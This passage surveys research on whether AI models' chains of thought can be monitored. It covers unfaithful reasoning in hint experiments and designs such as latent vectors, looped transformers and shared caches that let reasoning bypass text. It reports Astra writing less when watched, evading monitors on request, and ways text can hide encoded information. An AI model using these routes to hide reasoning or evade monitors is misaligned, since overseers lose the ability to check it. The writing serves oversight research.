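A chain of thought in clear English can also omit what decided the answer. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added a bias to their prompts, such as a suggested answer from a supposed expert. The models changed their answers because of the bias, but the models' explanations didn't mention it.

Yanda Chen and colleagues applied the idea to reasoning models in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). They added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

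Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on twelve open-weight models. The rate at which they acknowledged the hints ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and depended more on model family and training method than on size. It also depended on the type of hint, with models acknowledging only 35.5% of the hints that worked through consistency and 53.9% of those that worked through flattery or agreement with the user.

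These percentages depend partly on how researchers classify responses. Three methods applied to the same 10,276 responses gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. Young searched for keywords and found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but 28.6% of the final answers, so a monitor that reads only the answers would miss most of them.

Tests with planted hints also cover only one kind of omission. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes work by Arcuschin and colleagues, who found contradictions in models' answers without planting hints. For example, a model might answer yes to both "Is X > Y?" and "Is Y > X?" and give reasoning for each answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) adds that a network may follow several lines of computation at once and write down only one. An explanation can therefore acknowledge a hint and still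 be incomplete.

Some of a hint's influence is present before the model starts writing. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin trained probes on a model's state before the first token of reasoning. The probes predicted whether the model would use a hint as accurately as a language model that read the entire chain of thought. Reading the text therefore gave that monitor no advantage over the probes, though this doesn't prove that the decision was already final.

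In 2025, METR responded to the faithfulness studies by arguing that an unfaithful chain of thought can still be highly informative. A monitor needs text that helps it predict dangerous behaviour, and such text doesn't have to list every influence on an answer. Emmons and colleagues (2025) found that models mostly reveal their reasoning when a task is too hard to do without writing.

Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, measured how often eleven models followed a hint to a wrong answer without mentioning the hint. Simple hints stated the wrong answer in a tag next to the question, while complex hints gave a calculation that led to it. For each kind of hint, the researchers subtracted how often the model chose that answer with no hint. With simple hints, the difference ranged from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b to 38 for GPT-5.5.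 With complex hints, it was close to zero for most models and 5 points for GPT-5.5.

This fits the argument that hard reasoning has to appear in the text, but it doesn't isolate the cause. A model might have ignored the complex hints because it couldn't solve them without writing out its reasoning, or because it was less likely to follow a hint after writing out its reasoning about it.

The researchers therefore measured the necessity of chain of thought separately, as a model's accuracy at decoding a hint with chain of thought minus its accuracy when it had to answer immediately. For multiplying large numbers, chain of thought raised accuracy by 44 to 56 percentage points for GPT-5.5 but by at most 12 for Claude Opus 4.8. A safety case that relies on models having to write out their reasoning must show that this is true of each model it covers.

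Models also usually mentioned hints that they could have decoded silently. For each type of computed hint, every model followed the hint without mentioning it no more than 30% of the time, even where writing the computation down made little difference to accuracy. This tendency seems to be a habit, which training can change. In OLMo-3, a model whose developers released checkpoints from several stages of training, fine-tuning on examples made the model follow planted answers more often, but it usually said so. After further training on preferences between answers, it followed them less often but was more likely to present a planted answer as its own conclusion. Dhoot and colleagues warn that optimising a model against a monitor could stop it from mentioning hints at all.

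## Designs that let reasoning bypass the text

The argument that long reasoning has to appear in the text assumes that only a sampled token goes back to the first layer. Designers can add another path back to that layer, usually for efficiency, because a written chain of thought can run to thousands of tokens. The effect on oversight depends on how long a computation the new path allows and whether anyone can read what passes along it.

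### Reasoning in vectors

Coconut, a method that researchers at Meta published in 2024, replaces written reasoning with a chain of vectors. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, describe how models with such latent chains work:

1. The network reads the question as usual, followed by a marker that opens the reasoning phase.
2. For a number of steps, the software takes the top-layer vector at the current position and uses it as the input at the next position, without sampling a token.
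3. Another marker closes the phase, and the network writes its answer as ordinary text.

Write $h_t$ for the top-layer vector at position $t$ and $e$ for the table that gives each token its input vector. Ordinary generation and a latent chain then differ only in the next input:

$$x_{t+1}=e(\text{sampled token})\qquad\text{or}\qquad x_{t+1}=g(h_t)$$

Here $g$ either leaves the vector unchanged or transforms it in a fixed way. A vector of 8,192 numbers with 16 bits each can hold up to 131,072 bits, compared with fewer than 17 for a token. The step is also smooth, so gradients can pass through it and training can adjust each vector to suit the next pass, with no pressure to keep it meaningful to people.

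By Sheffield and colleagues' measure, a latent chain of $k$ steps has depth $kD$, where $D$ is the depth of one forward pass. The 60-layer model in the earlier example has $D=5{,}160$, so a thousand latent steps would give it a depth of 5.16 million. The deepest open models with a written chain of thought have depths below 17,000.

Some designs feed back a blend of words instead. If the network gives "an" a probability of 0.6 and "a" a probability of 0.4, the next input is 0.6 times the vector for "an" plus 0.4 times the vector for "a". The network never received such inputs during pretraining, so they have no ordinary meaning, even though they look more readable than a raw hidden state. Sheffield and colleagues count every blended step towards the depth, even if the software samples several tokens and averages their vectors.

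Abstract chain of thought, which Ramji and colleagues proposed in 2026, keeps discrete tokens but adds new ones to the vocabulary. The model learns to reason with the new tokens, and nothing in the training ties them to human language. A developer can log them, and each carries only a few bits. The depth is still $kD$ because the new tokens don't count as natural language.

Sheffield and colleagues considered a rule that would count any sufficiently narrow channel as a bottleneck, whatever passed through it. Under that rule, a model reasoning in abstract tokens would count as no deeper than one reasoning in English. They prefer their own rule because a monitor could find abstract tokens hard to follow, but they see some merit in the alternative. Latent vectors may start to outperform written reasoning at a smaller scale of training than abstract tokens do, so a rule that catches only latent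 vectors might still catch the designs that companies are most likely to adopt.

The full-bandwidth transformer of Wang, Cai and colleagues still writes tokens, but it also carries a hidden vector alongside them from each pass to the next. Over a context of 131,072 tokens, the 60-layer model could reach a depth of $131{,}072\times5{,}160$, or about 676 million. The longest path through the model bypasses the tokens, although they may still count as natural language if pretraining shaped the text and the hidden path together.

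Such a model's chain of thought would look ordinary to a monitor whether or not it contained the reasoning that mattered. The model might still write out its plans from habit, but Sheffield and colleagues expect it to lose that habit more easily than a model that needs the text to reason.

### Hidden state that adds little depth

Not every vector that passes from token to token adds this much. Mamba, a state-space model, carries a hidden state forward as it reads, and this looks like the same kind of recurrence. But its update has the form

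$$s_t=A_t\,s_{t-1}+b_t$$

where $A_t$ and $b_t$ don't depend on the earlier state within that layer. Two updates in a row give

$$s_t=A_tA_{t-1}\,s_{t-2}+\big(A_t\,b_{t-1}+b_t\big)$$

which has the same form again. A circuit can therefore combine the updates in pairs, as with the swapped cups, so the depth grows only with $\log n$, even though the software in practice goes through the tokens one by one. In a latent chain, each vector passes through the whole network before the next step, and no such shortcut is available.

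DeltaNets, another recurrent design, have somewhat more overhead, but their depth also does not grow in proportion to the length of the text. Kimi-K3, an open-weight model that uses DeltaNets, has noticeably more depth per layer than standard transformers, which Sheffield and colleagues find somewhat concerning.

### Running the same layers again

A looped transformer runs some or all of its layers several times before it produces a token. Huginn, which Geiping and colleagues built in 2025, has opening layers that process the text, a block that repeats, and closing layers that produce the token scores. In each loop, the block receives the output of the opening layers and its own previous state. Running more loops doesn't increase the memory needed for the weights.

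Looping the whole network $k$ times multiplies its depth by $k$, while looping only a block of layers multiplies only that block's depth. Suppose a 60-layer network has 5 opening layers, 50 middle layers that run four times, and 5 closing layers. This is equivalent to running $5+4\times50+5=210$ layers in sequence, so at 86 steps per layer the network's depth is 18,060 steps.

A 60-layer network that runs twice is about as deep as an ordinary 120-layer network, so looped networks aren't necessarily deeper than ordinary ones. But looping makes depth much easier to increase, because a developer can train at a low loop count and raise it later instead of training a bigger model. Huginn was trained with about 32 loops on average and could use 64 in tests.

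Nobody outside the companies knows how far this can go in large models. Adding loops doesn't always improve performance, and it makes some looped networks unstable. Two later models use far fewer loops than Huginn. Ouro has four, and Loopie, with 20 billion parameters, has two.

Looping may even make the hidden computation easier to inspect. A network that has learned to stop after different numbers of loops must be able to produce a token after each one, so a developer can decode its state after every loop. In one informal check on a version of Ouro with 2.6 billion parameters, the decoded token stayed the same through every loop in more than 95% of cases. A monitor could concentrate on the cases where it changed. However, many of those changes only affected the phrasing, and seeing one word replace another doesn't explain why the network made the change. The network also doesn't rely on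 the decoded words, whereas it has to read back the tokens of a written chain of thought.

### Ten loops and five cache slots

So far, the number of loops limits the depth. A change to the cache can remove that limit.

Every loop produces its own keys and values, so a network with ten loops needs a cache ten times as large for the repeated block. Geiping and colleagues describe a way to save memory by letting loops share slots. With ten loops and five slots, loop $r$ reads and writes slot $((r-1)\bmod 5)+1$:

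| Cache slot | Written first by | Then overwritten by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | loop 1 | loop 6 |
| 2 | loop 2 | loop 7 |
| 3 | loop 3 | loop 8 |
| 4 | loop 4 | loop 9 |
| 5 | loop 5 | loop 10 |

Now follow slot 1 while the network generates text:

1. At token 1, loop 1 stores its keys and values in slot 1.
2. Loop 6 of the same token replaces them with its own, which contain the results of five more loops.
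3. The network finishes token 1 and starts token 2. Loop 1 of token 2 reads slot 1 and gets what loop 6 of token 1 left there.
4. Token 2 builds on that result for five more loops, and its own loop 6 overwrites its entry in slot 1. Loop 1 of token 3 reads that entry, and so on.

Each new token therefore adds five loops to the longest path. After $n$ tokens, that path runs through

$$10+5(n-1)$$

loops. For a thousand tokens this comes to 5,005, although no token ever had more than ten. With a separate slot for every loop, loop 1 could read only the results of loop 1 at earlier tokens, and the path would stop at ten loops however long the text became.

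Geiping and colleagues point out that sharing makes the computation deeper than the number of loops, which they see as an advantage. It is a problem for oversight because it breaks the premise that only the chain of thought takes information from later layers back to earlier ones. The network still has to produce tokens, because each one gives it another ten loops, but the tokens could be a row of dots.

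The path is open only if the software finishes one token before starting the next, as it does when the model writes. When the model reads a prompt, the software usually processes all the tokens together, one loop at a time, so token 2 goes through loop 1 before token 1 reaches loop 6. Even when the path is open, a trained network may not send anything useful along it. Still, a developer who promises only a maximum number of loops per token has not limited the depth of a whole answer.

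### Memories and weight updates

Activation memories such as Memorilla create a slower version of the same loop. The longest chain of memories sets the depth. If an assistant stores a vector at the end of each session and starts the next session from it, then after 30 sessions the opaque path runs through all 30. Sheffield and colleagues find this somewhat less worrying than a latent chain because the loop is slow, and they discuss a variant of their measure that would exempt loops taking a day or a week per step. Agents that exchange vectors also form such chains, but much faster.

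In test-time training, the model updates its own weights as it processes text. The oldest and simplest form, dynamic evaluation, takes an ordinary gradient step on next-token prediction after each segment. The update is computed from the last layer's output but also changes the first layer, so information can return to the early layers without passing through a token. Training doesn't teach the network to exploit this path, because no gradient passes through the update.

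Newer versions remove that barrier. In a method called TTT-E2E, an outer training process looks for starting weights from which the updates will be most useful. Take a single update with learning rate $\eta$:

$$\theta'=\theta-\eta\,\nabla\ell_1(\theta)$$

The outer process adjusts $\theta$ to lower the loss $\ell_2(\theta')$ on later text. By the chain rule, its gradient is

$$\big(I-\eta\,\nabla^2\ell_1(\theta)\big)\,\nabla\ell_2(\theta')$$

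The factor in brackets describes how the update changes with the starting weights. With this factor included, training can favour starting weights that make the update store whatever will help later, in a form that need not make sense to people.

Sheffield and colleagues count both versions as adding depth with each sequential update. They would consider exempting dynamic evaluation, but not the version with an outer process. They don't count training between uses, such as a nightly update on the day's conversations, because they don't regard it as part of the system's reasoning.

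### DiffusionGemma: 28.6 times as deep, or 1.1

Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma, released in June 2026, generates text in blocks of 256 tokens. It starts each block with random tokens and revises all of them at once, in up to 48 steps. Between steps it passes on the current tokens and, for each position, a vector:

$$S^t=\mathrm{softmax}(\ell^t/\tau_t)\,W_E$$

Here $\ell^t$ contains the scores for every possible token, $\tau_t$ controls how evenly the probabilities spread, and $W_E$ is the table of token vectors. Each row of $S^t$ is therefore an average of token vectors, weighted by the probability the network assigns to each token.

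Whether these blends count as readable makes an enormous difference. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, calculated upper bounds for a context of 256,000 tokens:

| Model | Upper bound on opaque serial depth | Compared with Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B, which writes one token at a time | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, if its intermediate states are readable | 23,571 | 1.1 |
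| DiffusionGemma, if they are opaque | 608,016 | 28.6 |

The last figure assumes that the model runs all 48 steps. It usually stops after 12 to 16, which makes its depth about a third as large.

Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how much of the information in the blends the model needs. At every step they kept only the tokens with a probability above 3% and flattened the rest. Scores on coding, mathematics and science tests stayed the same. Keeping just the eight most likely tokens at each position worked as well. The information the model needs from these vectors therefore fits, on average, into a handful of tokens.

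Those tokens could still be a code, so the researchers compared them with the finished text on 800 prompts from real users. Of the tokens with a probability above 3%, more than 85% were guesses at the final text, even in the earliest steps. A token counted as a guess if it matched the final token at that position or up to ten places away, or was close in meaning to one of these. A smaller share of the eight most likely tokens fit this pattern. Late in the process, the model has often settled on one word, and the other seven are unrelated to the text. Those seven are probably noise, but the researchers couldn't rule out that they carry reasoning.

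DiffusionGemma also did about as well as Gemma 4 on monitorability tests. But its answers in those tests ran over many blocks, and the model passes only finished text from one block to the next. The tests are therefore weaker evidence of what it can hide within a single block.

Someone who can read the states may still be unable to follow the process. In one task, the model had to say how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, giving the answer before the reasoning. At step 4 it leaned towards 9. Over the next three steps it filled in the reasoning later in the text and changed the answer to 8. In another task, the model had to continue a number sequence but write "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. It sometimes wrote the 3, used it to calculate the later terms, and only then replaced it, so the finished text didn't show the digit the calculation depended on.

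For this model, the evidence favours the lower figure, 1.1. But that figure depends on measurements of one set of trained weights, while 28.6 follows from the architecture. Sheffield and colleagues still class DiffusionGemma as a high-depth model because pretraining on text did not give the vectors a clear ordinary meaning, and they expect tools for reading vectors to become less effective as models grow. Engels and colleagues warn that extensive reinforcement learning on outcomes could also make the vectors more opaque. Some other diffusion models, including LLaDA and Dream, pass only tokens between steps, so they have low depth even by the stricter rule.

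### Written and latent chains compared

In August 2026, Ferreira and colleagues directly compared monitors on written and latent reasoning. They used four versions of a one-billion-parameter Llama model: one that answered immediately, one that wrote out its reasoning, and two that reasoned in vectors. The last two were trained with CODI and SIM-CoT, methods in which the model learns from a teacher that writes out its steps. SIM-CoT also trains a decoder to turn each vector back into the corresponding step.

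The researchers added a correct hint to each question, such as a user's guess at the answer, and asked monitors to detect when the model relied on it. A case counted as reliance only if the model gave the hinted answer with the hint and a different answer without it. A monitor that only checked whether the answer matched the hint would therefore raise false alarms whenever the model would have answered correctly without the hint. Some models initially ignored the hints, so the researchers trained all the models to follow them.

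Reading the model's written reasoning helped a monitor on mathematics problems. When the model relied on the hint, its answer contradicted its last calculation 79% of the time, compared with 4% in other cases. Reading the reasoning did not help the monitor on common-sense questions, where the reasoning usually supported whatever answer the hint suggested. It did not mention the chosen option in 26% of cases where the model relied on the hint and 7% of other cases.

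To check this explanation, the researchers took the common-sense cases where the model had relied on the hint and replaced its reasoning with reasoning from unrelated questions. The monitor's score rose from 0.68 to 0.82 (guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1), showing that it had been using the mismatch.

The researchers used the logit lens to turn the latent models' vectors into words and trained a monitor on the result. On mathematics, this monitor did about as well as one that read written reasoning. SIM-CoT's own decoder did not help, and on common-sense questions it produced little more than phrases beginning with "People". In most settings, the best monitor was a probe on the model's internal state as it answered, whether or not the model had reasoned in text.

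The monitors were also tested on datasets they hadn't trained on, and did only slightly worse on mathematics problems. On questions about social situations, the probe's score fell to 0.74 for CODI and 0.53 for SIM-CoT, compared with 0.76 for the model with written reasoning and 0.88 for the model that answered immediately.

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the task and the monitor's access to internal states mattered more than whether the reasoning was written or latent. This is more encouraging for developers, who have that access, than for outsiders, who see only text. But the evidence comes from one small model that learned to follow hints for the experiment. Reasoning didn't help with the common-sense questions. Without hints, the model that answered at once got 68.3% right, the latent-reasoning models 66.4% and 64.4%, and the written-reasoning model 62.9%. Detecting a hint's influence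 at the moment of answering is also much easier than following a long plan through a thousand vectors.

### The case of GPT-6 Astra

In early September 2026, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's forthcoming model, GPT-6 Astra, used a looped transformer similar to Geiping and colleagues' design. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* reported that OpenAI announced on the same day that it would deploy the model with extra monitoring of its chain of thought. In response to the concern, Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, said the depth of the computation graph in its current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4".

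OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, reports that monitorability fell substantially from the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A second model tried to infer facts about each model's behaviour from its chain of thought, and did worse with Astra at most lengths of reasoning. Most of the difference is explained by Astra's tendency to write less, and sometimes almost nothing. The gap narrowed for longer chains of similar length, but remained in a few tests. A monitor that saw only actions did better with Astra than with Sol, while one that saw everything generally did worse.

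Astra also has much more control over the form of its reasoning. Controllability tests ask a model to solve a problem while following a rule in its chain of thought, such as avoiding certain words. In chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the rule 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 1.7%. In one example, when instructed to think about anything except the question, Astra described a sunlit desk and a mug, then answered correctly. A model that can do this on request could in principle keep a plan out of its chain of thought.

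When researchers told Astra to evade monitoring, it succeeded more often than Sol. In one test, learning that a monitor was reading its chain of thought was enough to make it write much less. But it could not hide long calculations. On mathematical side tasks that needed 1,000 to 32,000 tokens of output to solve, a monitor with access to everything always detected the hidden work. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) suggests that the risk may therefore be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. It adds that the findings come mostly from tests in which researchers asked for evasion, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall.

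OpenAI is "quite confident" that architectural changes don't account for the rise in controllability, and fairly confident that it didn't put significant direct pressure on the chain of thought through grading. Controllability rose during reinforcement learning, more than in earlier models, as did the ability to solve problems without writing out the reasoning. OpenAI makes no similar statement in the system card about the role of architecture in the overall fall in monitorability. Pachocki has said more generally that monitorability is getting worse for reasons that don't depend on architectural changes.

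A forum user then tried to measure serial computation from outside. The test gives a model starting values for four variables and a list of updates. With $a=8$, $b=9$, $c=2$ and $d=3$, the first updates might be

$$b\leftarrow b-d=6,\qquad d\leftarrow a+1=9,\qquad b\leftarrow b-c=4,\qquad c\leftarrow d-b=5$$

The model receives only the instructions, not their results, and must give the final value of one variable without writing out any reasoning. Astra handled about four times as many updates as Sol, and about seven times as many as GPT-4, before its success rate fell to 50%.

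The test's author later found that Astra could sometimes predict the result without doing every step, because multiplication and division make some results more likely than others. Two new versions avoided those operations. One used only swaps, and the other used only addition, subtraction and a bitwise operation called exclusive or. All the models scored lower on these versions, but Astra still led by a factor of about three.

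The author says the result alone proves nothing about architecture, but concludes that the depth of the computation graph, however OpenAI defines it, poorly predicts how much serial reasoning a model can do without text. Because the test's instructions are all in the prompt, a shared cache would help only if the software processed the prompt one token at a time. A reader suggested that the order of the steps strongly affects how many steps a model can complete.

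It is reasonable to suspect that Astra's architecture made it harder to monitor. Open models got hardly any deeper in the years after GPT-4, and Sheffield and colleagues think it plausible that OpenAI's models before Astra were about as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower. Astra could then be within a factor of two of GPT-4's depth and still be two or three times as deep as its immediate predecessors. Sheffield and colleagues consider the cause of the lower monitorability unclear, but think the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant part of it. Pachocki also didn't specify whether he meant the depth for a single token or for a whole answer. With a shared cache, the two could differ by a factor of thousands.

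Training is at least as plausible a cause. Controllability rose during reinforcement learning, and Deng, Choi and Shieber had already shown that a network can learn to do more steps in its existing layers. Shorter chains of thought also give a monitor less to read, regardless of depth. There is no public evidence that OpenAI shares the cache in this way, and a reader of the forum post objected that the company's public statements would border on outright lies if it did.

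These explanations are compatible, since a deeper network may give reinforcement learning more room to move reasoning out of the text. OpenAI's stated confidence deserves some weight because the company can compare training runs with and without the change. But its system card includes no such comparison, so outsiders can't check the claim.

### Asking companies to report depth

Sheffield and colleagues propose that AI companies track and publish the depth of their models. Depth is known before training. Tests of what a model can do without writing out its reasoning require a trained model, and their results also depend on how hard the testers try to bring out the ability.

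A company could report depth without revealing its architecture by giving it as a multiple of the depth of a model whose design is public. It would have to calculate both depths in the same way and with similar effort. The most important figure is the greatest depth in use. For looped models, the greatest depth at which the system would still work well is also informative, because it shows how far the company could increase the number of loops.

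The proposal also asks companies to disclose when they train a model on the outputs of a much deeper one. A shallow model trained this way might pick up skills it could not have learned under monitoring, such as hiding messages in its chain of thought. Systems that don't do general reasoning, such as image generators, would be exempt.

Pachocki's statement about Astra resembles such a report but is less complete. It gives depth as a multiple of GPT-4's, and GPT-4's design isn't public, so nobody outside OpenAI can turn the multiple into a number. Pachocki also doesn't define depth or specify whether the multiple covers a whole answer.

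A proper report would have settled the question about the cache, but it might not have predicted the fall in monitorability. If OpenAI is right about why Astra has more control over its reasoning, that control could have increased without any increase in depth. Engels and colleagues ask developers to repeat their tests on every new model that reasons in vectors, as well as reporting the depth figure, because the tests could show that people can read a model's reasoning even when that figure is high.

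## Text that carries more than it says

A depth figure counts every sampled token as a point where a person can follow the reasoning. Text can fail to show the reasoning in three ways. Suppose a model checks invoices and writes a sentence before each decision.

The text may omit reasoning. For example, a model might write "The invoice matches the order, so I approve it" when the supplier's name was the deciding factor.

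The text may be illegible. The model writes "inv ord ok marinade approve", and nobody can work out what "marinade" means here.

The text may also encode information in something other than its ordinary meaning. Suppose the model writes "The bill matches the order, so I approve it". It uses "bill" when the total is above 1,000 and "invoice" otherwise, and a later step uses that word to tell whether the total is above 1,000. The sentence is true, so a reader who checks it against the paperwork will find nothing wrong.

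### A test for telling them apart

A researcher with control over the model's input and its text could separate these cases in three steps:

1. Ask someone who knows the task, but not the model's answer, to explain what each sentence contributes.
2. Rewrite the text with the same meaning but randomly chosen wording, and let the model continue from the new version.
3. Change a suspected cause in the input, such as the supplier's name, and run the model again.

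| Kind of text | Can a reader follow it? | Does rewriting hurt performance? | Can the decision change for a reason the text leaves out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omits reasoning | yes | no | yes |
| Illegible | no | depends on whether the rewriter understood it | possibly |
| Encodes information | yes | yes | possibly |

In the second step, the rewriter has to choose its wording at random. If it always turns "bill" into "statement" and "invoice" into "account", the text looks different but still carries the code. The rewriter also has to preserve everything else, including the tone, which has proved difficult.

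Hint experiments like those of Chen and colleagues are a version of the third step. The second step is the relevant one for hidden codes, and small image classifiers give the clearest example of what it is meant to detect.

### Predicting through named concepts

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built classifiers that have to pass everything through concepts that people have named. One network, $g$, turns an image $x$ into a score for each concept. A second network, $f$, sees only those scores and predicts the label:

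$$\hat c=g(x),\qquad \hat y=f(\hat c)$$

The knee x-rays had ten concepts, such as bone spurs, and the label was the severity of arthritis. The bird photographs had 112 attributes, such as wing colour, and the label was one of 200 species. If a radiologist sees that the model has mistaken a smudge for a bone spur, she can correct the bone spur score and get a new prediction.

The image has no other route to the label, whatever the weights are. What the scores mean depends on training, and Koh and colleagues compared three methods. In independent training, $f$ learns from the true concepts and $g$ learns separately to predict them. In sequential training, $g$ learns first and $f$ then learns from its scores. In joint training, both learn at once by minimising

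$$L_{\text{label}}+\lambda\,L_{\text{concepts}}$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts matter.

On the birds, the independent model got 24.0% of species wrong, the sequential model 24.3%, the joint model 19.9% and an ordinary network 17.5%. Koh and colleagues note that the joint model can modify its concepts to predict the label better. You can't detect this from its concept accuracy, since it got 3.1% of the attributes wrong, compared with 3.4% for the other two.

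### What a model gains by leaking

*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) gives the example of an animal classifier with two concepts, fur and a tail. Cats and dogs have both, so the concepts can't distinguish them. But the scores are probabilities, so $g$ can encode the difference by giving cats a slightly higher score for fur and dogs a slightly higher score for a tail.

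To put numbers on the same example, let the loss on each concept and on the label be minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the true value. Half the animals are cats, so $f$ gives the correct label a probability of 50% without a code and 99% with one.

| | Fur | Tail | Concept loss | Label loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any animal, no code | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.020 | 0.693 | 0.713 |
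| Cat, with code | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.041 | 0.010 | 0.051 |
| Dog, with code | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.041 | 0.010 | 0.051 |

The code adds 0.02 to the concept loss and reduces the label loss by 0.68, so joint training with $\lambda=1$ will favour it. A larger $\lambda$ doesn't reliably help, because scores of 0.990 and 0.989 would add only about 0.001 to the concept loss, and $f$ can magnify the difference with a large weight. Every concept score still rounds to the correct yes or no.

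The damage appears when someone intervenes. Suppose that $f$ answers "cat" whenever the fur score is the higher of the two, and that a dog has a fur score of 0.97 and another score of 0.99. If a person correctly confirms that the dog has fur and sets the fur score to 1, the model will call it a cat.

### Leaks that nobody trained for

Joint training pushes $g$ to leak, but training the two stages separately isn't enough to prevent leakage. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues showed this in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021). They removed every four and five from a set of handwritten digit images and trained a network on the concepts "is a four" and "is a five", so the right answer to both was always no. They then froze that network and trained a second one to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two scores.

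It scored 69% instead of the expected 50%. The scores were never exactly zero, and they varied with the image. The score for "four" correlated at −0.72 with the direction in which the images differ most, and that direction alone predicts odd or even with 86% accuracy.

This is the concept-model version of Wu and colleagues' breadcrumbs. The first network was not trained to help the second, which used information already in the scores. The joint model is closer to pre-caching, because the label loss also shapes the scores.

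Another of their experiments shows how complete a leak can become. The label was yes if at least two of three independent numbers were positive, and the model had concepts for only the first two. With the true yes-or-no values, the best possible result is easy to work out. The measure is AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting half. The two known concepts agree half the time, which settles the label. Otherwise the third number decides, and the case gets a middle score. A positive and a negative case both get the middle score with probability $\tfrac12\times\tfrac12=\tfrac14$, so the AUC is

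$$\tfrac34+\tfrac12\times\tfrac14=0.875$$

A network given the true values reached exactly that figure. The jointly trained concept model reached 0.999, so its two scores must also have carried the third number.

Mahinpei and colleagues tried giving the model an extra, unnamed slot for the missing concept. The slot didn't reliably learn it, and sometimes held information about the two named concepts instead. They also tried forcing the concepts to be uncorrelated, but uncorrelated values can still encode a lot of information about each other. For example, a number equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1 is uncorrelated with its square, even though it determines the square.

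### Remedies and measures

The most direct remedy is to pass on only a yes or no for each concept. In the cat-and-dog example, this removes the code but also leaves the model unable to tell cats from dogs. Havasi and colleagues report that such hard-concept models generally predict worse than soft ones, and they propose two additions to make up the difference.

One is a side channel of unnamed yes-or-no concepts, which carries information the named ones lack. The unnamed concepts may be uninterpretable, but the user can switch the channel off and get a prediction based on the named concepts alone. The other addition predicts the concepts one after another, using earlier predictions to make later ones. Without this dependence, if an animal has either fur or scales and the model samples each independently at 50%, it will predict both a quarter of the time.

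They also define a completeness score for the named concepts:

$$C=\frac{I(y;c)}{I(y;c,x)}$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits that one thing reveals about another. For cats and dogs, the concepts reveal none of the one bit needed, so $C=0$. From this, the designer would know that an important concept is missing.

*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, 2022) proposes a remedy that keeps the scores soft. It runs the network many times with random units switched off, a technique called Monte-Carlo dropout, to get probabilities without the leaked information.

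Hard, yes-or-no concepts don't fully solve the problem either. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of randomly defined yes-or-no concepts captured a surprising amount of information about the digits. The bird model has 112 yes-or-no concepts, which can carry up to 112 bits, and identifying one of 200 species takes fewer than 8. Still, hidden information is easier to detect in hard concepts when training penalises wrong ones, because the model has to get whole attributes wrong to pass on information that the true attributes don't contain.

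Catching a soft code requires a measure other than accuracy. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) uses the information that the soft scores $\hat c$ add about the label once one knows the hard concepts $c$:

$$I(y;\hat c\mid c)=H(y\mid c)-H(y\mid \hat c,c)$$

$H$ is the remaining uncertainty. For the cats and dogs, it falls from one bit to zero, so the leak is one bit.

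More recent work has refined these measures. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) sorts the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the label, weakest first. It trains one classifier on the model's scores for the first few concepts and another on their true values, then repeats this with more concepts and averages the difference in performance. The result is zero if the scores never reveal more about the label than the true values do, and values near 1 indicate a serious leak. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) distinguishes task leakage, where a score reveals more about the label than the true concept does, from leakage between concepts.

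These measures compare the scores with a list of true concepts. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) criticizes the design itself, because training makes each internal representation sufficient to predict its concept but doesn't stop it from holding other information. According to *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025), leakage occurs when the image holds information about the label that the concepts don't capture, as is likely in most practical problems.

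### A photograph inside a street map

In 2017, Chu and colleagues found a hidden code in CycleGAN, a system that translates images from one style to another. The system learned to turn aerial photographs into street maps and then back into photographs. Training rewarded maps that looked like real maps and final photographs that matched the originals.

A street map doesn't show what is on a roof, but rooftop details reappeared in the final photographs. The network had stored them in the map as a faint, fine-grained pattern that people couldn't see. A 256 × 256 pixel image with three colour values per pixel has plenty of room for this. Changing only the last binary digit of each value would store $256\times256\times3=196{,}608$ bits.

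The loss rewarded an accurate final result, and the faint pattern made the map look hardly any less real, so the network learned to hide information without being rewarded for hiding it. The same is true of the cats and dogs.

In both systems, gradients could pass through the channel, so training could gradually adjust the sender and receiver together. Sampling tokens blocks these gradients, so chains of thought may not develop the same behavior.

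### The spare capacity of a sentence

Text has some of the same slack, because people can usually say a thing in several ways. Take the sentence "So the total is 42". It could begin with "So", "Thus", "Hence" or "Therefore". It could use "total" or "sum", "is" or "equals", and digits or words for the number. That makes

$$4\times2\times2\times2=32$$

versions with the same meaning, and choosing one of them can carry $\log_2 32=5$ bits. Two hundred such sentences could carry 1,000 bits, enough for a note of about 200 letters.

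The real capacity is lower if some wordings are rarer than others and the code has to keep the usual mix. If a model normally writes "So" 90% of the time and "Thus" 10%, the choice between them carries only

$$-0.9\log_2 0.9-0.1\log_2 0.1\approx0.47$$

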